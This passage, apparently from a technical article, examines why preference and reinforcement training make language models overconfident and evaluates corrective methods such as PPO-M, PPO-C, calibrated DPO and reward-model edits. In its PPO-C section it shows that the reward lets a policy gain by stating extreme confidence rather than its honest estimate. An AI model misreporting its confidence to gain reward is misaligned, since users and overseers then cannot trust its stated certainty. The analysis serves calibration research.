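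Leng and colleagues then ran PPO on two supervised models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. In the ordinary run, no training prompt asked for a confidence score. In a second run, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for one, and an ordinary reward model scored each response together with its stated confidence. They also tested a published DPO version of the Mistral model.

The next table averages their results over six question sets, for answers given without reasoning. AUC is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one, and guessing gives 0.5. The table's average confidence is accuracy plus expected calibration error (ECE), which is exact if the model is overconfident at every confidence level and slightly too high otherwise.

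| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, supervised | 51.5% | 0.426 | 94.1% | 0.551 |
| Llama3-8B, PPO | 54.1% | 0.411 | 95.2% | 0.545 |
| Llama3-8B, PPO with confidence prompts | 53.8% | 0.459 | 99.7% | 0.506 |
| Mistral-7B, supervised | 55.2% | 0.396 | 94.7% | 0.550 |
| Mistral-7B, PPO | 55.7% | 0.401 | 95.8% | 0.540 |
| Mistral-7B, PPO with confidence prompts | 55.4% | 0.411 | 96.5% | 0.536 |
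| Mistral-7B, DPO | 55.7% | 0.395 | 95.2% | 0.553 |

Leng and colleagues say that ordinary PPO made calibration worse. For Mistral-7B, that is true on five of the six question sets, though the changes are small. For Llama3-8B, ECE fell on four of the six. Average confidence rose on all six sets for both models, but Llama3-8B's accuracy often rose by more, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy. ECE can therefore fall even when a model is becoming more confident.

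The run with confidence prompts is much stronger evidence that the reward model's bias reaches the policy. On school maths problems and on an object-counting task, Llama3-8B's accuracy and ECE add up to 100%, and its AUC is exactly 0.5. A model that wrote "Confidence: 10" after every answer would get the same results. Llama3-8B answered 10% of the maths problems correctly. Mistral-7B changed less, which fits its higher $\beta$, but Leng and colleagues also used a different reward model and a lower learning rate for it.

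Preference training alone doesn't explain the overconfidence, most of which was there beforehand. In the supervised rows, before any reward model had scored them, both models were already about 94% confident on average but got only a little over half the questions right. Ordinary PPO added about one point of confidence. When the reward model's input included Llama3-8B's confidence scores, the bias removed the remaining variation in them.

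### Token probabilities and the early evidence

The first evidence that RLHF harms calibration came from token probabilities, not wording or stated confidence. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested the token probabilities of an RLHF policy as a quick side experiment. The policy looked very miscalibrated, but a single adjustment, setting the temperature to 2.5, largely fixed this on several tasks. This temperature raises every probability to the power $1/2.5$ and rescales the results to add up to one. With two options, a probability of 90% becomes 71%.

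The formula for the optimal policy suggests why one number could be enough. Suppose the reward is higher for answers the starting policy already considers likely, in proportion to the logarithm of their probability, so that $r = c\,\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Then

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+c/\beta}$$

Training raises every probability to the same power, and a temperature of $1 + c/\beta$ undoes this exactly. Real rewards won't follow this rule closely, and Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive training might do damage that adjusting the temperature can't repair. Wording seems harder to fix, since Zhou and colleagues found that raising the temperature didn't remove the models' preference for strengtheners.

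OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) summarises it, shows a similar loss of calibration from post-training. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports a more favourable result. GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions were right 93% of the time when their average probability was 0.96, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. This shows how much calibration can differ between models, but it doesn't measure the effect of post-training on either one, because it compares two generations of model.

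Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, then reported something that sounds like the opposite. They tested five chat models trained with human feedback and found that stated confidence was often better calibrated than the models' probabilities. Most of the models' developers didn't publish token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and used the share of the most common one. These are the ECE values for two of the models:

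| Model and source of confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, repeated sampling | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| ChatGPT, stated with one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| ChatGPT, stated with four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4, repeated sampling | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| GPT-4, stated with one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| GPT-4, stated with four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

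Across five models and three question sets, stated confidence with one guess had the lower expected calibration error (ECE) in 12 of 15 cases. But the improvement was often small, and the error remained high. GPT-4 still had a very large ECE of 0.350 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

These findings are compatible because the studies compared different things. Kadavath and colleagues and OpenAI examined how training changes token probabilities, while Leng and colleagues examined how it changes stated confidence. Tian and colleagues compared the two after training. For example, if RLHF raised the ECE of a model's token probabilities from 0.05 to 0.25 and the ECE of its stated confidence from 0.15 to 0.20, both would have got worse, but stated confidence would now be the better calibrated of the two.

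Kim and Kang more recently found that stated confidence had the higher ECE, which is harder to reconcile with Tian and colleagues' table. Kim and Kang used models much smaller than GPT-4, and their ranking of the measures often reversed when the prompt changed. Tian and colleagues also found that stated confidence had a less consistent advantage in Llama-2-70B-Chat, the only open model they tested. Larger models may be better at stating a sensible number, so the 2023 result shouldn't become a general rule about which measure to trust.

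### Sharpening under an unbiased reward

Reinforcement learning can make token probabilities overconfident even when the reward is unbiased. Suppose a calibrated policy gives its first choice a probability of 60% and its second choice 40%. Over all the questions where it does this, a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one averages 0.6 for the first choice and 0.4 for the second. If the policy can't distinguish these questions any further, the gap is 0.2, almost the same as in the hedging example. With $\beta = 0.05$, training raises the odds of the first choice from 1.5 to about 82, or a probability of 98.8%.

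The first choice is still right only 60% of the time. Users benefit from the change because the policy now almost always gives its best guess, which raises its accuracy from 52% to nearly 60%. But its token probabilities no longer reflect how likely that guess is to be right. This happens even though no rater or reward model in this example preferred a confident tone.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, make a version of this argument and test it on Qwen3-4B, a small open model that had already been through reinforcement learning. They trained it further on the same data in three ways, using supervised examples, DPO, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled answers to the same question. They measure confidence by the token probability of either the label the model chose or "Yes" when the model judges its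 own answer.

| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After supervised training | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

According to the paper's abstract, GRPO and DPO degraded the model's confidence. However, both methods lowered ECE, and GRPO left the AUC nearly unchanged. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy. The experiment is stronger evidence that supervised training can repair calibration than that reinforcement learning damages it, because any damage occurred before the experiment began.

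Their retrieval test shows the sharpening more clearly. On trivia questions, the original model's confidence was below 0.01 for 21.5% of questions and at least 0.90 for 69.4%, leaving only 9% in between. Its accuracy was 54%. After supervised training, about 82% of its confidence values fell between 0.10 and 0.90. Developers could then adjust how cautious a system is by changing the confidence threshold below which it looks up an answer. With the original model, almost any threshold gave the same result.

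Training can also make a model's stated confidence too high without a preference model. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that rewarding only correctness produced the most overconfident models among the schemes tested. Choosing models by benchmark score may add to the problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites an argument by Kalai and colleagues (2025) that most benchmarks give zero points for "I don't know", the same as for a wrong answer, so a developer who picks the highest-scoring model will tend to pick one that guesses.

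### Confident examples and the wording of the prompt

The example answers that a model imitates before preference training are another likely cause. Whoever wrote "The capital is Port Vila" presumably knew it, but the model learns to write the same plain sentence whether or not it has that knowledge.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared pretrained and post-trained versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. It measured their confidence on MMLU's multiple-choice questions from the probabilities they assigned to the four options. It tested the post-trained models with and without the chat format, which marks which text is the user's and which is the assistant's. Average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.06 for the pretrained models, 0.19 for the post-trained models without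 the chat format, and 0.22 with it.

Most of the harm therefore comes from the training and only a little from the format. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this training "instruction tuning", but they compare a pretrained model with one that has been through every stage of post-training. They therefore can't separate the effect of example answers from that of preference training. They also cite Zhu and colleagues (2023), who attribute the harm to instruction tuning and synthetic data.

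Nakkiran and colleagues tested the calibration of token probabilities in a pretrained Mistral-7B, a version trained on example answers, and a version that then went through DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated, so supervised training evidently doesn't have to ruin calibration. For stated confidence, the evidence suggests that supervised training does contribute to overconfidence, since Leng and colleagues' supervised models were already at 94%.

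The prompt can also raise stated confidence without any training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave models a question with an answer already filled in, presented as either the model's own or the user's, and asked how likely it was to be right. The models rated their "own" answers 18 points higher on average when giving percentages, and 27 points higher when choosing from phrases such as "somewhat high". Tian and colleagues lowered confidence by asking for four guesses, which cut ChatGPT's ECE on science questions from 0.234 to 0.065.

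Prompts also affect the reward models. When Leng and colleagues removed the instruction to give a confidence score and left only the score itself, the reward models still tended to favour high scores, but less strongly. Part of the apparent bias may come from the instruction's definition of the score as confidence in the "accuracy or helpfulness" of the response, since a reward model could treat a high score as a claim to have been helpful.

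### Separating reward bias from the other causes

The possible causes make different predictions, which an experiment could test:

| Cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Biased reward model | Hedges and low scores disappear under an ordinary reward model, but survive under one that is neutral about confidence |
| Sharpening | Token probabilities become extreme under any reward that separates the answers, even a simple check for correctness |
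| Confident examples | Overconfidence is present before reinforcement learning, and falls if the examples include doubt where the model lacks knowledge |
| Wording of the prompt | Confidence changes with the prompt while the model stays the same |

A good experiment would start three runs from the same supervised model, with the same questions and the same $\beta$, and change only the reward. The first run would use an ordinary reward model, the second a reward model with its bias toward confidence removed, and the third a check for correctness. Researchers would measure hedging, stated confidence and token probabilities throughout, and compare the runs at equal distance from the starting model. Otherwise, one reward might look more harmful only because it had moved the policy further.

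The hedging example adds a more specific test. If hedging drops because of a uniform penalty on hedges, the odds of a hedge should fall by about the same factor on right and wrong answers, and halving $\beta$ should square that factor. If it drops because training made the model more accurate, hedges should disappear mainly from the answers that the model now gets right.

Leng and colleagues' run with confidence prompts covers part of this design, and they repeated it with a corrected reward model. None of the studies above did the equivalent for wording. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated stated confidence to a small set of components inside the model that don't respond to whether the answer is correct. Changing ten of them improved calibration a good deal. The paper raises the possibility that post-training strengthens this mechanism, but it examined only models that had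 already been through post-training. Another approach would be to repeat this analysis on a pretrained model and on each later version, which would show when the mechanism appears.

On present evidence, no single cause accounts for all of the overconfidence. Sharpening is enough to explain extreme token probabilities, and it would occur even with a perfect reward. High stated confidence mostly appears before preference training, and a biased reward model then makes it nearly uniform if training prompts ask for confidence scores. Of the three effects, the loss of hedges is most naturally explained by reward bias, because reward models penalise hedges directly and the GPT-3 comparison places the change at the RLHF stage. However, the before-and-after evidence is weakest for this effect.

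### Overconfidence in recent models

Developers now train many models to reason at length, with rewards for answers that a program can check. This reduces the role of preference models but doesn't seem to have solved the problem. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that models trained this way are systematically overconfident. Their stated confidence clusters on the same few values for right and wrong answers, even under some methods that explicitly train calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that the clustering is already present before such training begins. During training, a model that almost never writes "40%" therefore has few chances to be rewarded for it.

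The best results come from large commercial models. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the correlation between models' stated confidence and their actual chance of being right. It averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models (o3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4) and 0.48 for the other models. The reasoning models also gave more precise numbers. About 61% of their confidence values were multiples of five, compared with 91% for the non-reasoning chat models.

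A high correlation doesn't make a model calibrated. If a model's stated confidence is 90% when it is right 60% of the time, and 95% when it is right 65% of the time, the correlation is perfect but the model is 30 points overconfident. The same study found that models tended to be overconfident on logical reasoning and on detecting false statements by other models. Still, 0.94 is a large improvement on the small models in Leng and colleagues' tests, whose scores hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The improvement can't be credited to reasoning alone, since the study reports that DeepSeek-R1 gave more nuanced estimates than smaller models in its family.

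How overconfident a model appears can also depend on the format in which it expresses its confidence. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested one model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model still expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could decline to answer, and 80% when it gave a number on a scale where 5 meant certain. When certainty was justified, it expressed certainty consistently in all three formats. Someone who tested only the numerical scale would conclude that the model rarely recognises its own uncertainty, although its wording usually showed it.

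That result comes from a single model's answers to prompts designed to bring out uncertainty. An ordinary user might ask for the capital of Vanuatu without mentioning confidence. Zhou and colleagues' 2023 comparison remains the main before-and-after evidence on hedging, but most of its prompts also asked for hedging. A developer could measure hedging on ordinary questions fairly easily by running the same questions through each saved version of a model and counting the hedges on right and wrong answers separately.

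## Correcting the reward model's preference for confidence

If a biased reward model helps to make a policy overconfident, developers can try to remove the bias before the policy learns from it. The correction could have either of two aims. One is an indifferent reward, which gives the same score to confident and hedged versions of the same answer. "The capital is Port Vila" scores the same as "I'm not sure, but I think it's Port Vila", and the two versions of the wrong answer, Luganville, also score the same as each other. The reward lost by hedging a right answer ($a$) and the reward gained by hedging a wrong one ($b$) are then both zero. Training with this reward no longer removes hedges, but it also doesn't teach the policy to hedge the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

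The other aim is a sensitive reward, with $a$ and $b$ both positive. Hedging then raises the expected reward when the answer is likely enough to be wrong. If the response states a confidence score, an indifferent reward does not depend on it, while a sensitive reward is higher for high scores on right answers and for low scores on wrong ones.

### Retraining the reward model on confidence scores

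Leng and colleagues propose two corrections for stated confidence. The first, PPO-M, changes the reward model before the policy trains with PPO. It starts with a trained reward model and preference pairs, filtered to those where the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. A system prompt asks for a confidence score, and each answer appears twice, once with a random high score and once with a random low one. For the Vanuatu question, the four texts might be Port Vila with "Confidence: 9", Port Vila with "Confidence: 2", and Luganville with each of those scores.

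Fine-tuning then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CRM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(\hat{x},y_w,\text{high}) - r(\hat{x},y_w,\text{low})\big) + \log\sigma\big(r(\hat{x},y_l,\text{low}) - r(\hat{x},y_l,\text{high})\big)\Big]$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the question with the confidence prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The first term falls when a high score earns more on the chosen answer, and the second falls when a low score earns more on the rejected answer.

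Each term compares two texts that differ only in the score, so a general preference for high scores can't reduce the loss. Suppose a high score raises the reward by the same amount $d$ for every answer. The loss per pair is then $-\log\sigma(d) - \log\sigma(-d)$, which is lowest at $d = 0$. A reward model that cannot tell chosen answers from rejected ones therefore minimizes the loss by ignoring the score.

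A more capable reward model can do better. If an answer with certain features is the chosen one with probability $p$, the loss is lowest when the bonus for high confidence on such answers is

$$d = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This is about 1.4 when $p$ is 0.8, zero when it is 0.5, and about −1.4 when it is 0.2. PPO-M therefore aims for a sensitive reward without needing an answer key.

The drawback is that the loss treats the chosen answer as correct. If both answers name the wrong capital, the better written one is still chosen, and the loss favours high confidence on it. The filter removes pairs that are close in quality, but a large gap doesn't guarantee that the chosen answer is right.

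The loss also uses only high and low confidence scores, so no training example makes a medium score the best choice for an answer with a medium chance of being correct. The bonus for a high score changes sign at $p = 0.5$, so a policy that maximizes reward should report high confidence whether its answer is 60% or 99% likely to be correct.

This loss does not compare the chosen answer with the rejected one, so the fine-tuning could damage the reward model's ability to rank answers. Leng and colleagues checked this on the original RewardBench pairs and found no significant difference. When they attached different scores to the same rejected response, the corrected model favoured the low score, whereas the original consistently favoured the high one.

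### Adjusting the reward during training

The second method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its output. It applies only to prompts that ask for a confidence score. For each answer to such a prompt, the procedure is:

1. Take the confidence score out of the text and rescale it to a number $s$ between 0 and 1.
2. Have the ordinary reward model score the remaining text. Call this $\hat{r}$.
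3. Compare $\hat{r}$ with $\Delta r$, a running average of past rewards. Despite its symbol, $\Delta r$ is a level rather than a difference. Each batch updates it to 0.1 times the new batch's mean plus 0.9 times the old average.
4. Give the policy the reward

$$r = \hat{r} + w\,(\hat{r} - \Delta r)(s - 0.5)$$

Leng and colleagues set $w$ to 2. If the policy leaves out its confidence score, $s$ defaults to 0.5 and the reward doesn't change.

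Suppose the running average is 0.5. An answer with a score of 1.2 and a stated confidence of 0.9 gets $1.2 + 2 \times 0.7 \times 0.4 = 1.76$. An answer with a score of −0.2 and the same confidence gets $-0.2 + 2 \times (-0.7) \times 0.4 = -0.76$, but it would get 0.36 with a stated confidence of 0.1.

| Score without the confidence line | Reward at 0.1 | Reward at 0.5 | Reward at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
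| 1.2 | 0.64 | 1.20 | 1.76 |
| −0.2 | 0.36 | −0.20 | −0.76 |

With $w = 2$, the formula simplifies to

$$r = \Delta r + 2s\,(\hat{r} - \Delta r)$$

The stated confidence works like the size of a bet that the answer will beat the average. Full confidence doubles the gain or loss, and zero confidence cancels the bet, so the reward in this example is 0.5 whatever the answer's quality. When the policy reports zero confidence on a prompt, this reward therefore gives it no incentive to improve the answer.

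Since the reward is linear in $s$, the policy maximizes its expected reward by reporting a confidence of either 0 or 1. Say the policy has a 60% chance that its answer will score 1.2 and a 40% chance that it will score −0.2. The expected score is 0.64, a little above the average, so the expected reward is $0.5 + 0.28s$. Honestly reporting 0.6 gives an expected reward of 0.668, while reporting 1 gives 0.78. A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score would make 0.6 the best report.

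The running average causes a separate problem, because an above-average score is counted as a correct answer. If a policy is right 90% of the time, and right answers score 1.2 and wrong ones −0.2, the average settles at 1.06. On a question where the policy has an 85% chance of being right, its expected score is only 0.99, so its best report is zero confidence. In general, with two fixed scores like these, the policy should report 1 when it is more likely to be right than usual and 0 when it is less likely. As the policy improves, the average rises, so the best report for the same 85% chance can change from 1 to 0.

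In practice, a correct answer can fall below the running average merely because the reward model gives low scores to every answer to that question. The Bradley–Terry loss allows this because it doesn't fix the level of the scores from one question to the next. The ordinary reward model also still penalises hedges in the remaining text, so a correct answer that begins "I'm not sure, but" could fall below the average too. In either case, PPO-C would favour a low confidence score for a correct answer.

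PPO-C is sensitive to how good an answer looks, but its incentives don't lead to calibrated confidence scores. Training that stops well short of the optimum may still bring the scores closer to accuracy, because it lowers some scores that were too high.

### Calibration after PPO-M and PPO-C

Leng and colleagues tested both methods on Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. Their ablation is the earlier run with confidence prompts, which differs from PPO-M only in using an uncorrected reward model. The figures below are averages over the six question sets, for answers given without reasoning.

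| Training | Llama3-8B: accuracy | ECE | AUC | Mistral-7B: accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 54.1% | 0.411 | 0.55 | 55.7% | 0.401 | 0.54 |
| Confidence prompts, uncorrected reward model | 53.8% | 0.459 | 0.51 | 55.4% | 0.411 | 0.54 |
| PPO-M | 54.4% | 0.375 | 0.56 | 55.7% | 0.327 | 0.52 |
| PPO-C | 53.6% | 0.334 | 0.54 | 55.1% | 0.353 | 0.54 |

Both methods had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than ordinary PPO on all six question sets, for both models, and accuracy hardly changed. In the ablation for Llama3-8B, correcting the reward model raised the AUC from 0.51 to 0.56, which is good evidence that the reward model's bias was causing harm.

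That is still close to guessing. For direct answers, the methods' average AUC barely differs from ordinary PPO's, and PPO-M lowered AUC for Mistral-7B, although Leng and colleagues say that both methods consistently raise AUC as well as lowering ECE. Most of the improvement in ECE must therefore come from lower confidence in general rather than on wrong answers in particular.

Llama3-8B remained overconfident on school maths problems after PPO-C training. When it answered them directly, it was right about 10% of the time and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.80, so its stated confidence was still around 90%.

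The results were more encouraging when the models reasoned before answering. On science questions, Mistral-7B's AUC was 0.579 after ordinary PPO, 0.658 after PPO-M and 0.695 after PPO-C. The paper's headline result also comes from answers with reasoning. On school maths, PPO-M reduced Llama3-8B's ECE by 6.4 points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points. The accuracy gain equals the difference between PPO-M's 77.0% and the ablation's 74.3%.

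Neither method seems to have made the models much worse as assistants. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn conversations, Llama3-8B scored 8.00 after ordinary PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M, 7.87 after PPO-C and 7.81 in the ablation. Leng and colleagues suggest that repeating the same system prompt across so much of the training data makes the prompts less varied and lowers quality somewhat. In further tests, MT-Bench scores tended to fall as the share of prompts with that system prompt rose.

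### Calibrated DPO

A policy trained with DPO has no separate reward model to correct, so Leng and colleagues add the PPO-M terms to the DPO loss itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CDPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CRM}}$$

In both parts, $r(x,y)$ is the DPO reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and $w$ sets the weight of the confidence terms. Keeping the original DPO loss protects the policy's ability to tell good answers from bad ones, which depends on small differences in probability.

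They started from a Mistral-7B model that had already been through DPO. As a control, they gave the same model more ordinary DPO on the same pairs, without the confidence terms. These are again averages for direct answers:

| Mistral-7B | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.7% | 0.395 | 0.553 |
| More DPO on the same pairs | 56.4% | 0.325 | 0.541 |
| Calibrated DPO | 56.4% | 0.264 | 0.609 |

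The control accounts for about half of the fall in ECE, so part of the benefit came from the extra data rather than the correction. But only calibrated DPO raised the AUC, which means its confidence scores became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. With reasoning, the AUC rose further, from 0.564 after DPO to 0.657.

Leng and colleagues describe the improvement in ECE as consistent across all six sets, but science questions are an exception. For direct answers to these questions, calibrated DPO had an ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.085 for the original model and 0.015 for the control. Its AUC was much higher than either (0.724, against 0.581 and 0.522). Its confidence scores were therefore better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, but they matched its actual accuracy less closely.

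Calibrated DPO may work better than PPO-M because it trains the confidence scores more directly. Its added terms raise the odds of a high confidence score after every chosen answer and lower them after every rejected one. Under PPO-M, the policy has to sample a low score before it can be rewarded for one, and a model that nearly always writes 9 or 10 will rarely sample one. Leng and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the two methods also started from different checkpoints.

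### Removing a hedging direction

All three of these methods act on a number at the end of the answer. To deal with hedges in the wording, Fein and colleagues edit the reward model's internal representation and train nothing. Their edit acts on the hidden state $h$, the list of numbers from which the last layer computes the score, and has three steps:

1. Write the same answer twice, plainly and with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", for several hundred questions from each dataset.
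2. Record the final hidden state of each text, subtract the average for the plain texts from the average for the hedged ones, and scale the result to length one. This gives a hedging direction $p$.
3. For any new answer, remove the part of the hidden state that lies along this direction before computing the score:

$$h_{\mathrm{null}} = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

For hedges, the strength $\alpha$ is 1, which completely removes the component of $h$ along $p$. The average shift caused by hedging points exactly along $p$, so if the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$, the edit necessarily reduces the average penalty to zero on the examples used to define $p$.

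After the correction, the reward model could still favour hedges on some questions and penalise them on others, because a hedge doesn't change the hidden state in exactly the same way every time. The next table shows averages over four question sets. Its last two columns split the questions by whether the reward model scores the plain right answer above the plain wrong one.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer, before | After | After the edit, plain right answer beats hedged one: ranked correctly | Ranked incorrectly |
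|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 34% | 46% | 59% | 40% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 60% | 63% | 39% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 64% | 68% | 48% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 70% | 72% | 33% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 60% | 65% | 39% |

The reward models no longer apply a blanket penalty to hedging. The average penalty for hedging a right answer fell from 22.6 points to between −3.6 and 1.8 points, depending on the model. The hedged version of a wrong answer now scores higher more often than not in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, up from one.

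The last two columns are more surprising, because the edit contains no information about which answers are right. After the edit, a reward model tended to score the plain version higher where it could rank the answers, and the hedged version higher where it couldn't, the latter in 18 of 20 combinations. Removing the shared penalty seems to have uncovered a weaker response that depends on how good the answer looks. A hedge may dilute the rest of a short text and pull its score towards the middle, which would lower high scores and raise low ones.

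These win rates don't show how large the remaining rewards for hedging are, and the test questions use the same hedge that defined the direction. Fein and colleagues checked more broadly on RewardBench 2, where they found 257 cases in which the edit changed a reward model's top-scoring response. GPT-5.1 rated how much uncertainty each response expressed, from 1 to 10. The new top responses averaged 3.29, compared with 2.40 for the ones they replaced. The edit therefore affects other expressions of doubt too, though this check doesn't show whether the doubt was justified.

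### How far to push the edit

Fein and colleagues applied the same idea to confidence labels. They built directions for "low", "medium" and "high", removed them at several strengths, and measured how closely the label that each reward model favoured tracked whether it could answer the question. The table gives the correlations:

| Reward model | Unedited | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 1.5$ |
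|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

For Skywork-Qwen-8B, removing the directions completely raised the correlation from 0.182 to 0.386, but a strength of 1.5 lowered it to 0.008. At that strength, the correction removes a component of the hidden state and adds half of it back with the opposite sign, which can turn a preference for a label into a preference against it.

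The two models based on Llama got worse even at full strength. Fein and colleagues suggest that in reward models with little bias, the response to a confidence label is mixed with useful information about whether the answer is right, and the edit removes both. They say a suitable strength significantly improves every model, but for Skywork-Llama-8B the best result is 0.353 against 0.350, with uncertainty of about 0.009 on each. A developer would also need questions with known answers to choose the strength, since the wrong strength can destroy the signal the edit was meant to recover.

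The edits did little harm to ordinary rankings. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before and after removing the hedging direction, and no newer model's accuracy changed by more than 0.6 points. The OpenAssistant model's accuracy fell more, from 26.4% to 24.2%.

However, accuracy measures only the order of the scores, and a policy also responds to the gaps between them. In one of the Skywork models, removing the hedging direction shrank the average gap between chosen and rejected responses from 20.2 points to 5.2. Since training reweights answers by $\exp(r/\beta)$, dividing every gap by four has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by four. A developer who swapped in the edited model and changed nothing else could get a policy that learns much less from the reward, and its hedges might survive only because training was weaker.

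Fein and colleagues didn't train a policy with any of their edited reward models. They tested the edit for length bias by having reward models pick the best of 64 responses, but they didn't repeat that test for hedging. It is not yet known whether a policy trained on the edited reward would keep its hedges, let alone put them on the right answers.

### Editing the reward head for several attributes

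Removing a direction from the hidden state has the same effect as changing the final layer's weights. If $w_r$ is the list of weights, then

$$w_r^\top\big(h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p\big) = \big(w_r - \alpha\,(w_r^\top p)\,p\big)^\top h$$

BiasReducer, the method of Liu and colleagues, edits those weights directly. For a superficial attribute such as length or confidence, it uses

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_r - \lambda\,(w_r^\top c)\,c$$

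leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero. Here $c$ is the direction for the attribute, scaled to length one, and $\lambda$ is the strength. This is the previous edit with a different way of choosing the direction and the strength.

To find the directions, Liu and colleagues train a small encoder on about 54,000 preference pairs. The encoder gives each of seven attributes its own coordinate: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and agreement with the user. It learns from simple text measurements how much of each attribute a response has, and for most attributes it also learns from rewritten responses which way the coordinate should move. Some rewrites raise confidence and others lower it, but the encoder learns hedging from the text measurements alone. Liu and colleagues then compute the direction $c$ from the covariance between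 the hidden state and the attribute's coordinate across ordinary responses.

Fein and colleagues' paired texts keep the answer the same, so their direction mostly reflects the hedge. But in ordinary responses, confident wording tends to accompany right answers, so a covariance direction for confidence may also pick up some of what makes an answer correct. To guard against this, BiasReducer chooses, for each attribute, the strength that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than two points.

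For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by how strongly the reward varies with each one and how much each edit changes the scores. It doesn't need to know which responses people preferred. One version applies only the top edit, and the other combines up to four. The table shows average accuracy over five reward models:

| Benchmark | Unedited | One edit | Up to four edits |
|---|---|---|---|
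| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 58.7% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 48.5% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 73.0% | 73.9% |

These gains provide little evidence about confidence. In Arena-StyleConflict, people preferred the shorter response even though the longer one had at least as much formatting, and RM-Bench-Hard also sets quality against style. JudgeBiasBench does test assertiveness, but the 73.9% is an average across assertiveness and six other biases, such as length and sentiment, so a method could raise that average by six points without improving on assertiveness.

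Hedging and confidence were among the attributes that BiasReducer could select, but the accuracy figures don't show how much those edits contributed. Selection was also easier on JudgeBiasBench, because the method chose its edits separately for each of the seven biases. Ordinary training data mixes the biases together, so a confidence edit might rank too low to be applied.

Unlike the hedging direction, BiasReducer has been tested in policy training. Liu and colleagues trained two small policies with GRPO, using one of the reward models before and after editing, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged the results. Qwen3-4B scored 4.53 out of 10 for quality with the edited reward and 4.29 with the unedited one, and the edited reward also made its responses less wordy and less sycophantic. Llama-3.2-3B's responses improved in the same two ways, with almost no change in quality. The judge rated only quality,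 verbosity and sycophancy, so the experiment doesn't show how the edit affected the policies' hedging or calibration.

At $\lambda = 1$, the edit aims for indifference by removing the score's linear dependence on the attribute's coordinate. A larger $\lambda$ reverses the old preference, so hedged text might score higher than plain text whether it is right or wrong. Nothing in the method rewards a hedge for being justified, although some sensitivity to whether it is justified could survive by accident, as it did in Fein and colleagues' tests.

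### When the reward model knows less than the policy

Even a sensitive reward depends on how the reward model evaluates the answer. PPO-M learns to recognise answers that people would choose, and PPO-C compares the reward model's score with an average. When the hedging direction is removed, the reward model's remaining response depends on which answers it can rank. None of these methods uses the policy's own uncertainty as an input.

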